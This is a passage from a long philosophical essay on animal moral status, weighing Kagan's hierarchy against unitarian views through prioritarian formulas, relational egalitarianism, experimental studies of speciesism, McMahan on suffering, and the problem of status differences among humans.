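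Relational egalitarians, whom Crummett calls social egalitarians, want people to live together as equals, free from oppression. Elizabeth Anderson, a leading defender of this view, objects to an unequal distribution only if it causes, embodies or results from an unjust social hierarchy. So she would not object if people on one isolated planet were better off than people on another. Crummett quotes her story about how her teacher John Rawls reacted to *Amadeus*, a film in which the composer Salieri is driven mad by Mozart's greater talent. Rawls was appalled by the film's sympathy for Salieri, because he thought it envious to treat someone else's natural gifts as an injury to oneself.

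Crummett doesn't say whether people are right to discount natural gaps, because he thinks either answer undermines Kagan's argument. If they are right, the gap between mice and people is unobjectionable even if both have the same status, so unitarians are not committed to the conclusion that Kagan calls absurd. If they are wrong, Kagan can accept that humans should have priority over elves, and mice over sharks. But he would then be dismissing people's intuitions about those cases while trusting a very similar intuition about mice and people.

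The first option also creates problems for unitarians. Prioritarians care about how badly off someone is, whatever the cause, and Nagel's example of the two children works just as well if the disability is congenital. A unitarian who exempted natural gaps would have to explain why the disabled child still has priority. Those who want to help wild animals, as Horta and Faria do, can't easily discount natural causes, since nature causes most of the suffering they want to relieve. Unitarian prioritarians therefore do better to accept that the mouse has a strong claim and distrust the intuition that it doesn't.

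Nagel's example also gives Kagan a partial reply by showing that people don't always discount natural disadvantages. The reply is partial because Crummett claims only that this tendency influences some judgements. We can also test Crummett's explanation by changing the cause of the mouse's low welfare. Suppose a laboratory designs a contented animal from scratch, and it is just like a mouse. Its low welfare has a human cause, yet it still seems to have no urgent claim against comfortable people. If so, a natural cause cannot be the whole explanation for the judgement about ordinary mice.

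### Ways out for Kagan

A prioritarian can avoid Crummett's cases by looking only at present welfare. An elf's welfare on a given afternoon need not be higher than a human's, while a mouse's is much lower than a person's if Kagan is right about the goods mice lack. Humans then have no special claim against elves, but a unitarian still faces the problem of mice. However, this view ignores past misery and makes it hard to say what is wrong with a gap in life expectancy between two groups who are equally happy while alive.

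Kagan could instead say that a longer lifespan raises a being's status because it makes more welfare possible. But then elves would have a higher status than humans, which is what the elven philosopher was trying to prove.

Crummett considers whether Kagan could avoid the problem by appealing to sufficientarianism. If elves and humans are both above the baseline for beings of their status, neither has a complaint, and the same could be true of sharks and mice. Because people have a higher baseline than mice, Kagan could still object if people had as little welfare as mice do. But only sufficientarians can give this reply, and Kagan meant his argument to work with any plausible distributive principle. Prioritarianism, for example, has no baseline above which the difference between 80 and 800 units stops mattering.

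Crummett also thinks the escape depends on a coincidence, because judgements about which lives are good enough follow a species' usual lifespan. Elves would think that an elf who died at eighty had been denied a decent life, much as humans think about the death of a child. So the human judgement can be right only if humans happen to live about as long as a being of their status needs to, and the same must hold for other animals. Animals that have few offspring and invest heavily in each do tend to live longer and have more complex minds. But this wouldn't show that their lives are long enough, since the true baseline might be so high that no animal reaches it.

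These judgements follow lifespan, which suggests another explanation that involves neither status nor natural causes. People may be comparing each life with what was possible for the being that lived it. A human who gets 80 of a possible 100 units and an elf who gets 800 of a possible 1,000 have both had four-fifths of what was possible for them. Neither therefore has the stronger claim by a standard like Vallentyne's fraction, provided that we measure benefits in welfare. If society shortened human lives by withholding resources, the humans would fall short of what was possible for them, and the gap would be unjust. The contented mouse has no complaint, while a shark that died at two because of poor conditions would have had almost nothing of what was possible for it.

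This standard fits Crummett's cases better than status does, and a unitarian can accept it. It has difficulties, especially with people whose disabilities limit what is possible for them. But if people are using even roughly this standard, someone who judges that the mouse has no complaint need not think that the mouse counts for less.

### Whether social rank can wrong an animal

If relational egalitarians are right, the injustice in human dealings with animals lies in how people rank and treat them, not in how much welfare each side has. But this idea may not apply to animals. In *Relational equality and the status of animals*, Magaña and Cass consider three reasons for doubt: animals cannot treat us as equals in return, they don't understand that they are ranked below us, and many philosophers deny that they are our moral equals.

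They answer the first doubt by arguing that rank depends on institutions as well as on how individuals treat one another. Institutions assign rank by distributing rights, powers and protections, and by expressing an attitude in doing so. A legislature can raise or lower an animal's position even though the animal cannot vote or return respect. Spain recently raised the position of some animals by strengthening their legal protection.

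On the second doubt, Magaña and Cass grant for the sake of argument that an inferior rank cannot damage an animal's sense of self-worth, but argue that it can still do harm because people find it easier to disregard the interests of those at the bottom. They also argue that damage to self-respect cannot be the only wrong that a hierarchy does. If it were, the caste system would not wrong Dalit children until they had a developed sense of self-respect. They think claims of justice arise whenever institutions coerce or profoundly influence a sentient being.

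Magaña and Cass are less certain about the third doubt. One answer is that animals are our moral equals. Another, which they credit to Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen's *Relational egalitarianism and moral unequals* (2023), is that relational equality does not require moral equality. If both answers fail, they propose that institutions should give an animal a social rank proportionate to its moral status.

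Their view distinguishes two groups of animals that the argument from distribution treats alike. Human institutions control nearly everything that happens to a farmed hen but have little to do with most wild mice. So a relational egalitarian can object strongly to the hen's treatment without thinking that anyone must compensate the mouse for being a mouse. Crummett similarly says that strong claims seem more plausible where human action has produced the distribution. But a relational view can be combined with either unitarianism or hierarchy, as the fallback to proportion shows, so it cannot decide between them.

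### Bias in judgements about animals

Sebo accepts much of Kagan's account of what unitarianism and hierarchy imply, but he distrusts nearly every intuition Kagan uses to choose between them. He thinks people underestimate what animals are capable of, partly because they notice happiness and autonomy more easily in humans. When an animal's life does seem limited, they tend to blame its nature instead of its living conditions. He thinks people also underestimate animals' moral status, because they favour their own species and because a higher status for animals would require them to change almost everything about how they live.

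He also suspects that people confuse status with other reasons for putting humans first. We know more about how to help humans, can often help them more easily, and have reciprocal relationships with them. Someone who considers a simple choice between a person and a fish may be responding to these reasons, even if the philosopher describing the case means to set them aside.

Kagan could allow for bias by adjusting his intuitions in the animals' favour. Sebo answers that people would have to use their intuitions about animals to decide how large the adjustment should be, and those intuitions are biased too. He would rely more on general principles, such as equal consideration of interests. He believes that the gap in status between a human and a fish would then disappear entirely.

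Fischer argues that Kagan is inconsistent. Kagan has said elsewhere that ordinary intuitions don't count for much in moral philosophy, yet he dismisses equality between people and animals because it is so counterintuitive. He also rejects common sense when it approves of factory farming, though he trusts it when it ranks people above animals. Fischer adds that nothing in the theory requires Kagan to reject the common view of factory farming. The theory would agree almost entirely with common sense if it used a hierarchy in which status drops steeply below the normal human level, with a boost for infants and disabled humans because of what they could become or could have been. Kagan rejects such a hierarchy but, according to Fischer, gives no argument against it.

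### Experiments on why people put humans first

In *Humans First*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues tested whether people value humans above animals because humans have more advanced minds. They ran six online studies in the United States, with 1,919 participants after exclusions. They mostly asked which of two individuals a person should help if they could help only one.

In the first study, 250 people chose between cognitively impaired humans and chimpanzees who needed the same life-saving medicine. The researchers told participants that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had the same mental capacities, and that all could suffer equally. The second study, with 253 people, added chimpanzees enhanced to a human or superhuman level. The third, with 559 people, replaced the chimpanzees with monkeys or with invented extraterrestrials called Atlans. Some participants read that Atlans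 typically have advanced minds, and others read that they typically have basic ones, with a few exceptions in each case.

| Choice | Human first | Neither first | Non-human first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired human or chimpanzee, both at the higher level | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| Impaired human or chimpanzee with greater capacities | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
| Human or chimpanzee, equal capacities (second study) | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
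| Human or chimpanzee with greater capacities (second study) | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |
| Human or Atlan, typically advanced species | 55.1% | 36.4% | 8.6% |
| Human or Atlan, typically basic species | 60.2% | 32.0% | 7.7% |
| Human or monkey | 85.3% | 8.4% | 6.3% |

Species mattered more than mental capacity, though fewer people put the human first when the chimpanzee had the greater capacities. Participants also applied the standard of mental capacity unevenly. In the first study, 48 per cent put a more capable chimpanzee ahead of a less capable one, while only 32 per cent did the same with two humans.

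Kagan can explain part of this. He gives impaired humans a higher status than animals with similar minds because of the capacities they could have had, so he too would put the impaired human ahead of an equally capable chimpanzee. This does not explain why most people favour a typical human over a chimpanzee with an equal or better mind. His view also implies that an impaired Atlan from an advanced species should get the same boost as an impaired human, because it could have had an advanced mind. But participants treated such Atlans no differently from equally limited Atlans whose whole species had basic minds.

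Some of the preference may be partiality. In a study with 394 people, 79 per cent thought a human rescuer should give food to trapped humans rather than to chimpanzees of similar ability, but 60 per cent thought a chimpanzee rescuer should give it to the chimpanzees. Parents put their own children first without believing that their children have a higher moral status, and people may feel the same way about their species. Partiality cannot explain the whole preference, because participants supported favouring one's own species more strongly when the rescuer was human.

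In the last study, which had 249 participants, 57 per cent were willing to harm a monkey to help a human, but only 35 per cent were willing to harm an Atlan, although they rated the two species' mental capacities about equally. Caviola and colleagues suggest that some people have a specific bias against animals, but they regard this finding as exploratory.

Participants in these studies chose whom to save or help, but the researchers didn't ask them about distribution, such as whether it is unjust that mice have less welfare than people, or who should get a small benefit that would be the same size for either. Some participants may have favoured the human because they thought a human had more years to lose. If most people's preference does come from species membership, it is poor evidence for a hierarchy based on mental capacities, but this doesn't show that humans and animals have equal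 status.

*Speciesism in AI* (2025) compares language models with human participants on similar dilemmas and on a questionnaire about attitudes to animals. Most models scored slightly below the average person for speciesism, and the paper tentatively concludes that models give less weight than people do to species as such and more to cognitive capacity. That is closer to Kagan's view, but it is hardly independent support for him, since models learn from human writing and from their developers' further training.

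### How much the bias explains

Kahane and Caviola, who also worked on *Humans First*, ask what such findings imply for ethics in *Are the Folk Utilitarian About Animals?*. They describe a study in which 224 adults and 249 children aged six to ten chose between saving one human and saving one or more dogs. Sixty-one per cent of the adults saved one human over a hundred dogs, whereas 71 per cent of the children saved the hundred dogs, and 35 per cent of the children would save even a single dog over the human. The children rated the mental capacities of humans and dogs much as the adults did, so they were not simply unaware that humans are cleverer.

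The adult view therefore seems to develop late, and Kahane and Caviola suspect that eating meat is part of the reason. In one experiment they cite, ethical arguments for vegetarianism led meat-eaters to endorse speciesist beliefs more strongly than arguments about health did. In another study, of 257 people, those with stronger speciesist attitudes also tended to have stronger racist and sexist attitudes, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.41. But adults may judge better than children because they have learned something about what makes a human life valuable. A moderate correlation with prejudice also doesn't show that everyone who ranks humans higher does so out of prejudice.

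Kahane and Caviola think it would be premature to dismiss the intuition altogether, because several factors shape it and some may be morally relevant. They conclude only that people without these biases would still see humans as having a higher status, but by a much smaller margin. They say this fills the gap that Fischer found, because it gives Kagan a reason to accept common sense about which beings have a higher status but not about how much higher it is. They also note that most of their evidence concerns when it is wrong to harm some to save others. This evidence doesn't directly support Kagan's claim that the same pain matters more in a human.

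For a prioritarian, a small correction to the mouse's status can undo what the adjustment was meant to achieve. Under the relative level, a person at 80 has priority over the contented mouse at 9 only if the mouse's status is below about 0.11. If bias has led us to put that status at 0.1 when it is 0.2, the mouse has priority again.

### Whether any theory can do without such judgements

Hierarchy theorists can answer that everyone in this dispute relies on judgements about cases. Prioritarians appeal to Nagel's two children, and unitarians who want a distributive principle need a similar case to support it. Even the general principle of equal consideration of interests attracts people partly because it condemns racism and sexism, which they are already sure is right to condemn. A principle can also be biased if people accept it after thinking about only some of the beings it applies to.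 Kahane and Caviola quote McMahan's view that common moral intuitions have some presumptive authority unless they can be explained by collective self-interest, factual error or another discrediting source.

Sebo doesn't deny this. He thinks simple cases are useful for clarifying concepts and objects only to letting them decide so much, especially where people have so much to gain from one answer. A hierarchy theorist can reply that self-interest poorly explains the judgement about contented mice in particular. Leaving out some cheese would be a much smaller sacrifice than giving up meat, and people who think factory farming is indefensible may still find it absurd that a happy mouse should have priority over them.

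Crummett's argument is harder to answer in this way, because he relies on judgements about cases as much as Kagan does. Bias towards our own species cannot explain why people see no injustice in the long lives of elves, since humans would gain from a claim against them. People also have little at stake in a comparison between a mouse and a shark. A hierarchy theorist who trusts judgements about cases has to count these two as well, and in both, people accept a very large gap in welfare between beings that Kagan's theory treats as equals.

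## Double counting, equal pains and unequal humans

Someone who trusts the judgement about contented mice must still explain why a being's mental capacities should affect how much its welfare matters. Critics of hierarchy doubt there is a good explanation, and doubt even more that we could rank people above animals without also ranking some people above others.

### Counting the same capacities twice

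Kagan and the unitarians agree that a drowning person usually has more welfare at stake than a drowning mouse, because human capacities make a richer life possible. Kagan then gives the person's welfare extra weight because of the person's higher status, which rests on much the same capacities. Brouwer and van der Deijl object that this counts the capacities twice, which they find unfair and unnecessary. If the extra welfare at stake for the person does not outweigh the mouse's distributive claim, they suggest giving welfare more weight relative to distribution. For a prioritarian, that would mean a smaller γ, which would reduce the priority of the worst-off people as well as that of mice.

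The strength of the objection depends on the formula. Suppose a mouse has a status of 0.1 and its well-being rises from 5 to 6, while a person's rises from 50 to 60. Each gains a tenth of the well-being in the best life open to it. The table shows the ratio of the value of the person's gain to the value of the mouse's.

| Formula | γ = 0 | γ = 1/2 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 10 | 3.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
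| Outside weight | 100 | 32 | 10 | 1 |
| Relative level | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Status applied twice | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The person gains ten times as much welfare as the mouse, so valuing the person's gain at ten times the mouse's counts capacity once. With no priority to the worse off, the outside weight raises this ratio to 100, so the objection holds in that case. But the mouse's limited capacities also keep its welfare low, which strengthens its claim whenever γ is above 0. At γ = 2, without any adjustment for status, the mouse's gain is worth ten times the person's. Under the relative level, status exactly cancels this effect, so the person's gain is worth ten times the mouse's however strong the priority.

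The objection therefore has little force against someone who uses status only to adjust distributive claims, provided that status is proportional to capacity. It does apply to Kagan, who thinks that status also affects the value of welfare.

Brouwer and van der Deijl add that when richer capacities make no difference to the welfare at stake, it is even less clear why they should count. They imagine a villain who forces us to divide a fixed amount of pain between a human and an animal, both of whom will forget it immediately afterwards. The human's ability to appreciate fine art seems irrelevant to how we should divide the pain.

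Kagan could reply that one fact may support a conclusion in two ways. A nurse with a fever has reason to stay home both because she needs rest and because she might infect her patients. Similarly, the ability to plan makes a richer life possible and makes a being more of an agent. As Ouyang explains Kagan's view, agency matters to status because an agent has a will that merits respect. But respect for someone's will is most obviously a reason not to override their choices, and it is harder to see why it should make their toothache count for more. Lloyd thinks autonomy is a more promising basis for rights than for giving someone's welfare more weight. A theory of rights would not help a prioritarian here, because the priority formula ranks outcomes.

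Another reply is to base status on features that have no effect on a being's capacity for welfare. If welfare depended only on pleasure and pain, and status only on rationality, no capacity would count twice. It is then hard to explain why rationality should affect how bad a harm is. Bees can see ultraviolet light, and nobody thinks this makes it worse to injure one. Rationality seems more important than ultraviolet vision, but the obvious explanation is that it allows a being to live a better life, which is a fact about its capacity for welfare. Someone could coherently insist that rationality matters in itself, and those who cannot believe that contented mice have urgent claims may accept this view for that reason. But then their judgement about mice supports their account of status, and the account cannot explain why the judgement is true.

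Separating status from capacity for welfare also creates a problem for the relative level. That formula gives comfortable people priority over contented animals only if the animals' status is roughly as low as their welfare, and there is no reason to expect this if the two depend on unrelated features. A clever animal with dull feelings might have a status of 0.8 and a welfare of 4. Its relative level would be 5, so it would take priority over a person at 10, even if its life were as good as such an animal's life could be.

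Status-adjusted welfare, the measure proposed by Rethink Priorities, likewise counts a capacity twice if both welfare and status depend on it. Otherwise, status needs a separate justification.

### Toothaches and stubbed toes

Kagan supports his claim that status affects the value of welfare partly with a case, also used by Jean Kazez, in which a human and a mouse have equally painful toothaches. According to Lloyd, Kagan judges that it matters more to prevent the human's toothache. Lloyd agrees, but argues that this is because the human loses more welfare even if the two pains are equal, since a toothache also interferes with friendship, learning and other human pursuits.

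To remove this difference, Lloyd imagines a human and a dog who each stub a toe. The human is walking along doing nothing in particular. Neither expects the pain, which soon fades, and both forget it at once. Lloyd thinks that the two pains matter equally, and that if the dog's were slightly worse, it should come first. Kagan agreed in conversation, but later wrote to Lloyd that he was now inclined to think the human's pain counts for more, though he felt this less strongly than in the toothache case.

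Some people will find Lloyd's verdict hard to accept when the pains are worse. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, considers a choice between giving a human child a painful toothache and giving a young rat a slightly more painful one. Equal consideration of interests seems to favour sparing the rat, which Arneson says contradicts common sense. But a toothache also harms a child in ways other than the pain itself.

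Stubbed toes are a better test than toothaches because so little else is at stake, but that also makes the test rather insensitive. If the pain is worth one unit and the dog's status is 0.4, the human's pain counts for only 0.6 of a unit more than the dog's, which is easy to overlook. Status might also matter only for serious harms, as Lloyd concedes. A better case would involve severe pain that does the human no other harm.

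McMahan (2021) explains in *Suffering and Moral Status* why such cases are hard to construct. Pain can keep a person from work, thought and other pleasures that an animal never had. It can damage the rest of a life, as sexual abuse in childhood often does, and people usually have longer and richer lives to damage. Understanding can also make pain better or worse. McMahan regards these as facts about what surrounds the suffering, not the suffering itself. With them set aside, he is tempted to agree with David DeGrazia, who has asked how intelligence or sensitivity could affect how much a given amount of pain matters.

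McMahan's example is the pain of his kidney stones, the worst he can remember. Much of the time it filled his whole consciousness and drove out thought. A dog or a chimpanzee could have almost exactly the same experience. If a stranger could relieve only one of them, McMahan thinks it should be him. If the stranger instead tossed a coin and the animal won, McMahan could complain that people have reasons to be partial to one another, or that he was losing more because of the pain. But he doubts that he could honestly complain that the stranger had ignored his higher moral status.

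### Suffering without a past or a future

McMahan still leans towards hierarchy, partly because of a thought experiment about beings that can feel pleasure and pain but have no memories, desires, intentions, hopes or fears, and never will. He calls them "unconnected individuals" because nothing in their minds links them to their past or future. Some very simple animals may be like this, but his argument only requires that such beings be possible.

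McMahan thinks that unconnected individuals are replaceable. If one of them ceased to exist and an exact duplicate immediately began to have the experiences it would have had, nothing would be lost. So the individual does not matter in itself, although its pain does, and we have a reason to stop that pain for its sake. In McMahan's terms it has moral standing but no moral status. (He reserves "status" for beings that matter in themselves. In the terms used so far, an unconnected individual has standing and the lowest possible status.)

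McMahan finds it hard to believe that our reason not to make a person suffer is no stronger than our reason not to make an unconnected individual suffer equally. He concludes that we have two kinds of reason to prevent suffering, one based on how bad the suffering is and the other on the sufferer's status.

To illustrate how they might combine, he compares an unconnected individual whose suffering has a value of −100 with a person whose suffering has a value of −90. If only the badness of the suffering counted, we should help the unconnected individual. But if the person's status doubles the strength of the reason to help, their suffering counts as −180 and we should help them instead. Any multiplier above about 1.11 would have the same result.

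Status could instead add to the strength of the reason. McMahan rejects a fixed addition because status should make more difference the worse the suffering is. An addition of 10 would bring the person only to −100, level with the unconnected individual, but would increase the importance of a mild headache many times over. If the addition is always proportional to the badness of the suffering, it is equivalent to a multiplier.

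Kagan's multiplier, by contrast, is 1 for persons and a fraction for animals. If an animal has half a person's status, suffering of −10 counts as −10 in the person and −5 in the animal. McMahan dislikes the implication that the animal's suffering makes the outcome worse by less than it is bad for the animal. On his view, all suffering counts at least in full, and status can only make it count for more. He thinks Kagan could say the same, since Kagan calls the choice of 1 for persons arbitrary. Kagan could assign 1 to unconnected individuals and 2 to persons, with most animals in between. The animal's suffering would then count as −10 and the person's as −20.

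Doubling everyone's status makes no difference to any choice under the outside weight, because it doubles every score. It also makes no difference under the relative level with the power curves. But it can change choices under the relative level with the exponential curve used earlier for lives below zero. On that curve, a small benefit to a person at 10 is worth about 2.7 times as much as the same benefit to a person at 20. Doubling everyone's status would reduce this to about 1.6 times. Our choice of unit for status would then affect how much priority poor people have over rich ones.

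McMahan's numbers also limit how steep the hierarchy can be. If persons count for twice as much as beings that do not matter in themselves, no animal can have less than half a person's status. Even under the relative level, a contented mouse would then keep its priority over a comfortable person. For the mouse's status to be as low as 0.1, a person's multiplier would have to be at least 10. McMahan is unlikely to accept a multiplier that large for suffering, because he finds it hard to believe that an animal's suffering could matter much less than a person's. His hierarchy is probably too shallow to solve Kagan's problem, unless status affects distributive claims far more than it affects how much pain matters.

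The thought experiment also does little to show that status varies among ordinary animals. A mouse has memories and desires, so it is not an unconnected individual. Someone could accept McMahan's judgement and still hold that, above this very low threshold, equal suffering always matters equally. McMahan considers this view and finds it appealing. A unitarian might also question whether the two pains in his comparison are equal, since it is hard to imagine agony without any desire for it to end.

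McMahan's main reason for going further comes from the ethics of killing. Suppose surgeons can save a 20-year-old only with an organ from a young pig, which would otherwise live for ten years, or from a dying man, who has a few days left and refuses consent. The pig has more good life to lose, yet McMahan thinks the surgeons should kill the pig, because the man has a higher status. To him, reasons not to kill do not seem fundamentally different from reasons not to cause suffering, so if status affects one, it should affect the other. But he still feels that status affects killing much more, and admits that this makes him uncomfortable. A formula that applies the same status to every gain and loss of welfare cannot reflect that difference.

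### What a small difference in status would do

If status depends on psychological capacities, it should vary among humans too. Arneson calls this the Singer Problem, after Peter Singer. The task is to find a principle that ranks humans above other animals because of their superior minds, but ranks all humans equally even though their minds differ. Arneson points out that utilitarians do not need to solve it, because they add up interests regardless of who has them. Prioritarians have to consider who gains, and in their standard formula the only thing that matters about that person is their level of welfare.

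Suppose two people both have a welfare of 10 and could gain the same small amount, but one has a status of 1 and the other a lower status. The table shows the strength of the second person's claim as a percentage of the first person's.

| Status of second person | Outside weight | Relative level, γ = 2 | Status applied twice, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 73% |
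| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

A two per cent difference in status matters little when a good can be shared. If two people had 198 units of welfare to divide, the ideal division by relative level would be 100 for one and 98 for the other. But if they are equally badly off and only one can have the benefit, the person with the slightly higher status gets it, and the same would happen in every one of a thousand such choices.

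A fairly small difference in status can also reverse the verdict that prioritarians want in Nagel's case of the two children. On Parfit's figures, with the curve −1/w, the family should move to the city to help the disabled child. If the disability were cognitive and lowered the child's status, the family should instead choose the suburb once that status fell below 0.9 under the outside weight, or below about 0.95 under the relative level. A principle meant to protect the worse off would then weaken the child's claim because of the same disability that makes them worse off.

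Arneson thinks that disabled people who are badly off have strong claims to help. His example is someone with schizophrenia or an intellectual disability who would greatly enjoy a holiday in Bermuda. Such a person may often get less welfare than others from the same resources, which weakens their claim. But if they would benefit as much as someone better off, Arneson thinks it is more urgent to help them. He makes an exception for humans so severely impaired that they are not persons, for whom he thinks this urgency "rings false".

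### People who could have had other capacities

Kagan tries to limit the effect on disabled people by counting more than actual capacities. A being's status can also rise because of its potential capacities, which it may develop later, and its modal capacities, which it could have had by now. A baby, for example, has the potential capacity to read a novel. Ouyang illustrates modal capacities with Tom, who became cognitively impaired in a car accident ten years ago. Without the accident, he would now have the capacities of an ordinary adult, and on Kagan's view this raises his status.

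Modal capacities come in degrees, depending on how different things would have had to be. A small change in the past would have been enough to spare Tom his accident. Lloyd explains that a dog could have had a human-like mind only if someone had developed an extraordinary treatment or its genes had been very different, so this possibility hardly raises its status. Kagan can therefore rank severely disabled humans above dogs without appealing to species membership.

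He does not claim that this achieves full equality. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* he writes that most people will at first find it hard to accept that severely impaired humans count for less, but that they should accept it on reflection because the alternatives are less plausible. Suppose someone's actual capacities alone would give them a status of 0.1, and their modal capacities raise it to 0.5. Under the relative level at γ = 2, their claim would rise from 1 per cent of a typical person's claim at the same welfare to 25 per cent. It would still be no stronger than the claim of a typical person who is twice as well off.

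In *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, DeGrazia (2016) replies to an earlier version of Kagan's proposal. He compares a human who could have been a person to a kicker who narrowly misses a field goal in American football. The team's supporters may reasonably feel more regret than if the ball had gone far wide, but the team gets no points for a goal it could have scored. Likewise, it may be regrettable that someone did not become a person without that being a reason to give them a higher status.

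DeGrazia also imagines two infants born without the brain structures needed for consciousness, one because of a problem in the womb and the other because of its genes. In the earlier version of his view, Kagan suggested that nobody could have existed with different genes. The first infant could then have been a person and the second could not, so only the first would have a higher status, which DeGrazia finds implausible. Kagan's later view avoids this result. Lloyd reports that Kagan is now inclined to think an individual could have had different genes, and Ouyang explains that modal capacities raise the status only of beings that already have sentience or agency, and neither infant has these.

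DeGrazia's example of genetic enhancement is harder to answer. If a treatment that could turn dogs into persons became available, any untreated dog would be one that could have been a person, so its status would rise even though the dog itself had not changed. Kagan can say that the increase would be small while the treatment was rare. Lloyd considers a similar treatment that makes dogs somewhat more intelligent, which most dogs receive as puppies. A dog called Rover misses it because of a mix-up at the vet's. On Kagan's view, Rover's status is now well above that of a dog with the same mind in our world. Under a status-adjusted formula, the treatment of other dogs would have strengthened Rover's claim to a benefit, or at least changed its strength.

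Lloyd presents believers in hierarchy with a dilemma. If status depends on what an individual's mind can actually do, some disabled humans will have roughly the status of dogs. If it depends on something more remote, such as what the individual could have been or what is typical of its species, it is hard to see why that should matter morally.

The most promising defence of modal capacities that Lloyd finds is that no one should lose most of their moral status through bad luck. But the luck that matters to fairness does not depend on how narrowly someone missed a better life. He compares a child whose parents lost a fortune on the stock market just before the birth with a child whose family has been poor for generations. The first child came closer to being rich, but both are poor through no fault of their own and have equal claims to help. Narrowly missing out often feels worse, and Lloyd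 thinks this explains why people suppose it is worse in itself.

The defence also leaves an asymmetry unexplained. Suppose a genetic fluke gave a dog a human-like mind. The dog could easily have been ordinary, but Kagan would not lower its status for that reason. Good luck can therefore raise a being's status a great deal, although bad luck is not supposed to lower it much. Kagan calls the asymmetry puzzling, and he has said he would be more comfortable with an account of modal status that rested on more than brute intuition.

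Unitarians avoid the dilemma, but some unitarian views may still disadvantage disabled humans. A unitarian consequentialist may have to treat a typical person's toothache before a disabled person's, because the typical person usually has more welfare at stake. Lloyd thinks this is much less objectionable than saying that equal interests count unequally. He adds that a unitarian who is not a consequentialist could ignore differences below a certain size. A unitarian prioritarian can also reply that if the disabled person is worse off, each unit of welfare they gain counts for more.

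### A few fixed levels

Modal status does not help with differences among ordinary adults. If memory is one of the relevant capacities, someone with a poor memory would have a slightly lower status than someone with a good one. Kagan calls this the problem of normal variation and regards it as the most worrying implication of his view.

One of Kagan's answers is that these differences are tiny compared with the difference between a person and a fly, so we may ignore them in practice. He finds this mostly reassuring but, as Ouyang notes, concedes that most people will reject any difference in status among ordinary adults, even one with no practical importance. And in a priority formula, a tiny difference can determine who gets an indivisible benefit. This can happen even when we don't know exact welfare levels, because if we were equally unsure about two people's welfare, the slightly higher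 status would still break the tie.

Kagan's other answer is practical realism, the view that we should judge moral rules by how well they would work for agents with our limited knowledge and motivation. People could not reliably place individuals on a continuous scale, and the more levels a scale had, the more mistakes they would make. He therefore expects the best rules to recognise perhaps four to six levels, with one level for all ordinary adults. As an illustration, he suggests the following:

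- persons
- animals close to being persons, such as great apes, dolphins, whales and squid
- highly intelligent animals, such as dogs, pigs and parrots
- middling animals, such as rabbits, cows and squirrels
- lower animals, such as fish, reptiles and most birds
- insects, spiders and other animals with the simplest minds.

We would normally assign an animal to a level by its species or a broader biological group, with exceptions in clear cases. If a golden retriever began to write poetry and discuss its summer plans, we should treat it as a person. Humans with severe impairments might be another exception, though Kagan is unsure where they would go. They might share a level with the animals closest to persons. But if people cannot reliably tell who falls just short of being a person, or cannot bring themselves to treat disabled humans as lower, the best rules might put all but the most extreme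 cases on the same level as everyone else.

This would give ordinary adults equal status, but it moves the problem to the boundaries between levels. Suppose pigs have a status of 0.8 and cows 0.6. Under the relative level at γ = 2, a pig's claim is nearly 1.8 times as strong as a cow's at the same welfare. The least capable animal on the pig's level may have a mind barely superior to that of the most capable animal on the cow's level, yet their statuses would still differ by the full 0.2.

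Lloyd also doubts that practical realism can secure equality for humans with severe disabilities. The difference between their capacities and a typical adult's is not negligible. If we ignore that difference and consider only actual capacities, a status level broad enough to include both groups would also include dogs and cows. Kagan can appeal to modal status to exclude the animals, but then he needs to explain why modal status matters, and Lloyd thinks he has not done so.

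Prioritarians face a further difficulty, because practical realism concerns which rules people should follow, whereas the priority formula is supposed to determine which outcomes are better. Our inability to measure small differences in capacity is a good reason not to act on them, but it does not show that they make no difference to the value of an outcome. Kagan allows that, on some theories of what makes moral rules correct, the levels would be literally true and not just a useful fiction. A prioritarian who wants s to be exactly 1 for every ordinary adult needs such a theory.

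Arneson considers a similar strategy that doesn't treat human equality as a fundamental principle. On this view, we treat people equally because the relevant capacities are complex and hard to measure, and because prejudice distorts our attempts to compare them. He thinks the strategy is worth exploring but doubts that it captures what most people believe. He is sure that many people are more intelligent than he is, but thinks that if he were badly off, it would still be more urgent to help him than to help them. If equality were only a precaution against error, a cheap and reliable test of mental capacities would undermine his claim to priority.

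### Thresholds and degrees

Another way to secure equality is to say that everyone above a certain threshold has the same status. John Rawls called a feature that works like this a range property. For example, all points inside a circle are equally inside it, however close some are to the edge. Rawls thought that, in the same way, everyone with at least a minimal capacity for a sense of justice and a conception of the good is equally entitled to justice.

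Arneson objects that Rawls neither says where the threshold is nor explains why differences above it do not matter. If someone claimed that tall people have a higher status than short people and put the threshold at six feet, we would want to know why a seven-foot person did not rank higher than a six-foot one. Replacing the sharp line with a wide grey area makes the boundary look less arbitrary, but does not explain why differences above it do not matter. The most perceptive saint may differ from a person who barely qualifies at least as much as that person differs from a being that just falls short.

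He is equally doubtful about capacities that a being either has or lacks, because they tend to be too trivial. The ability to set oneself a goal may be one such capacity. A being that set itself a goal only three times in its life, once a decade, and each time decided only to have lunch would have this ability, but it hardly seems to qualify as a person on that account. We value the ability to set sensible goals for good reasons, and that ability comes in degrees.

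Zuolo (2019) argues in *Misadventures of Sentience* that unitarians face the same difficulty. Alasdair Cochrane, for example, bases equal moral worth on having interests, which he says an individual either has or lacks. Zuolo compares this to having money, since we can ask how much someone has as well as whether they have any. A shrimp, if it feels anything, probably has fewer and simpler experiences than a mammal, so in a sense it is less sentient. Someone who treats all sentient beings as equals has therefore also chosen a threshold, and needs to explain why differences in degree above it do not affect status.

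Zuolo does not think these objections necessarily defeat every range property. Unitarians can also answer that they already take account of degrees of sentience through welfare. If a shrimp can feel only faint pain, less is at stake for it, so they need not also give its pain less weight. Believers in hierarchy cannot use this answer to explain why people are equal, because they hold that differences in capacity matter beyond their effects on welfare.
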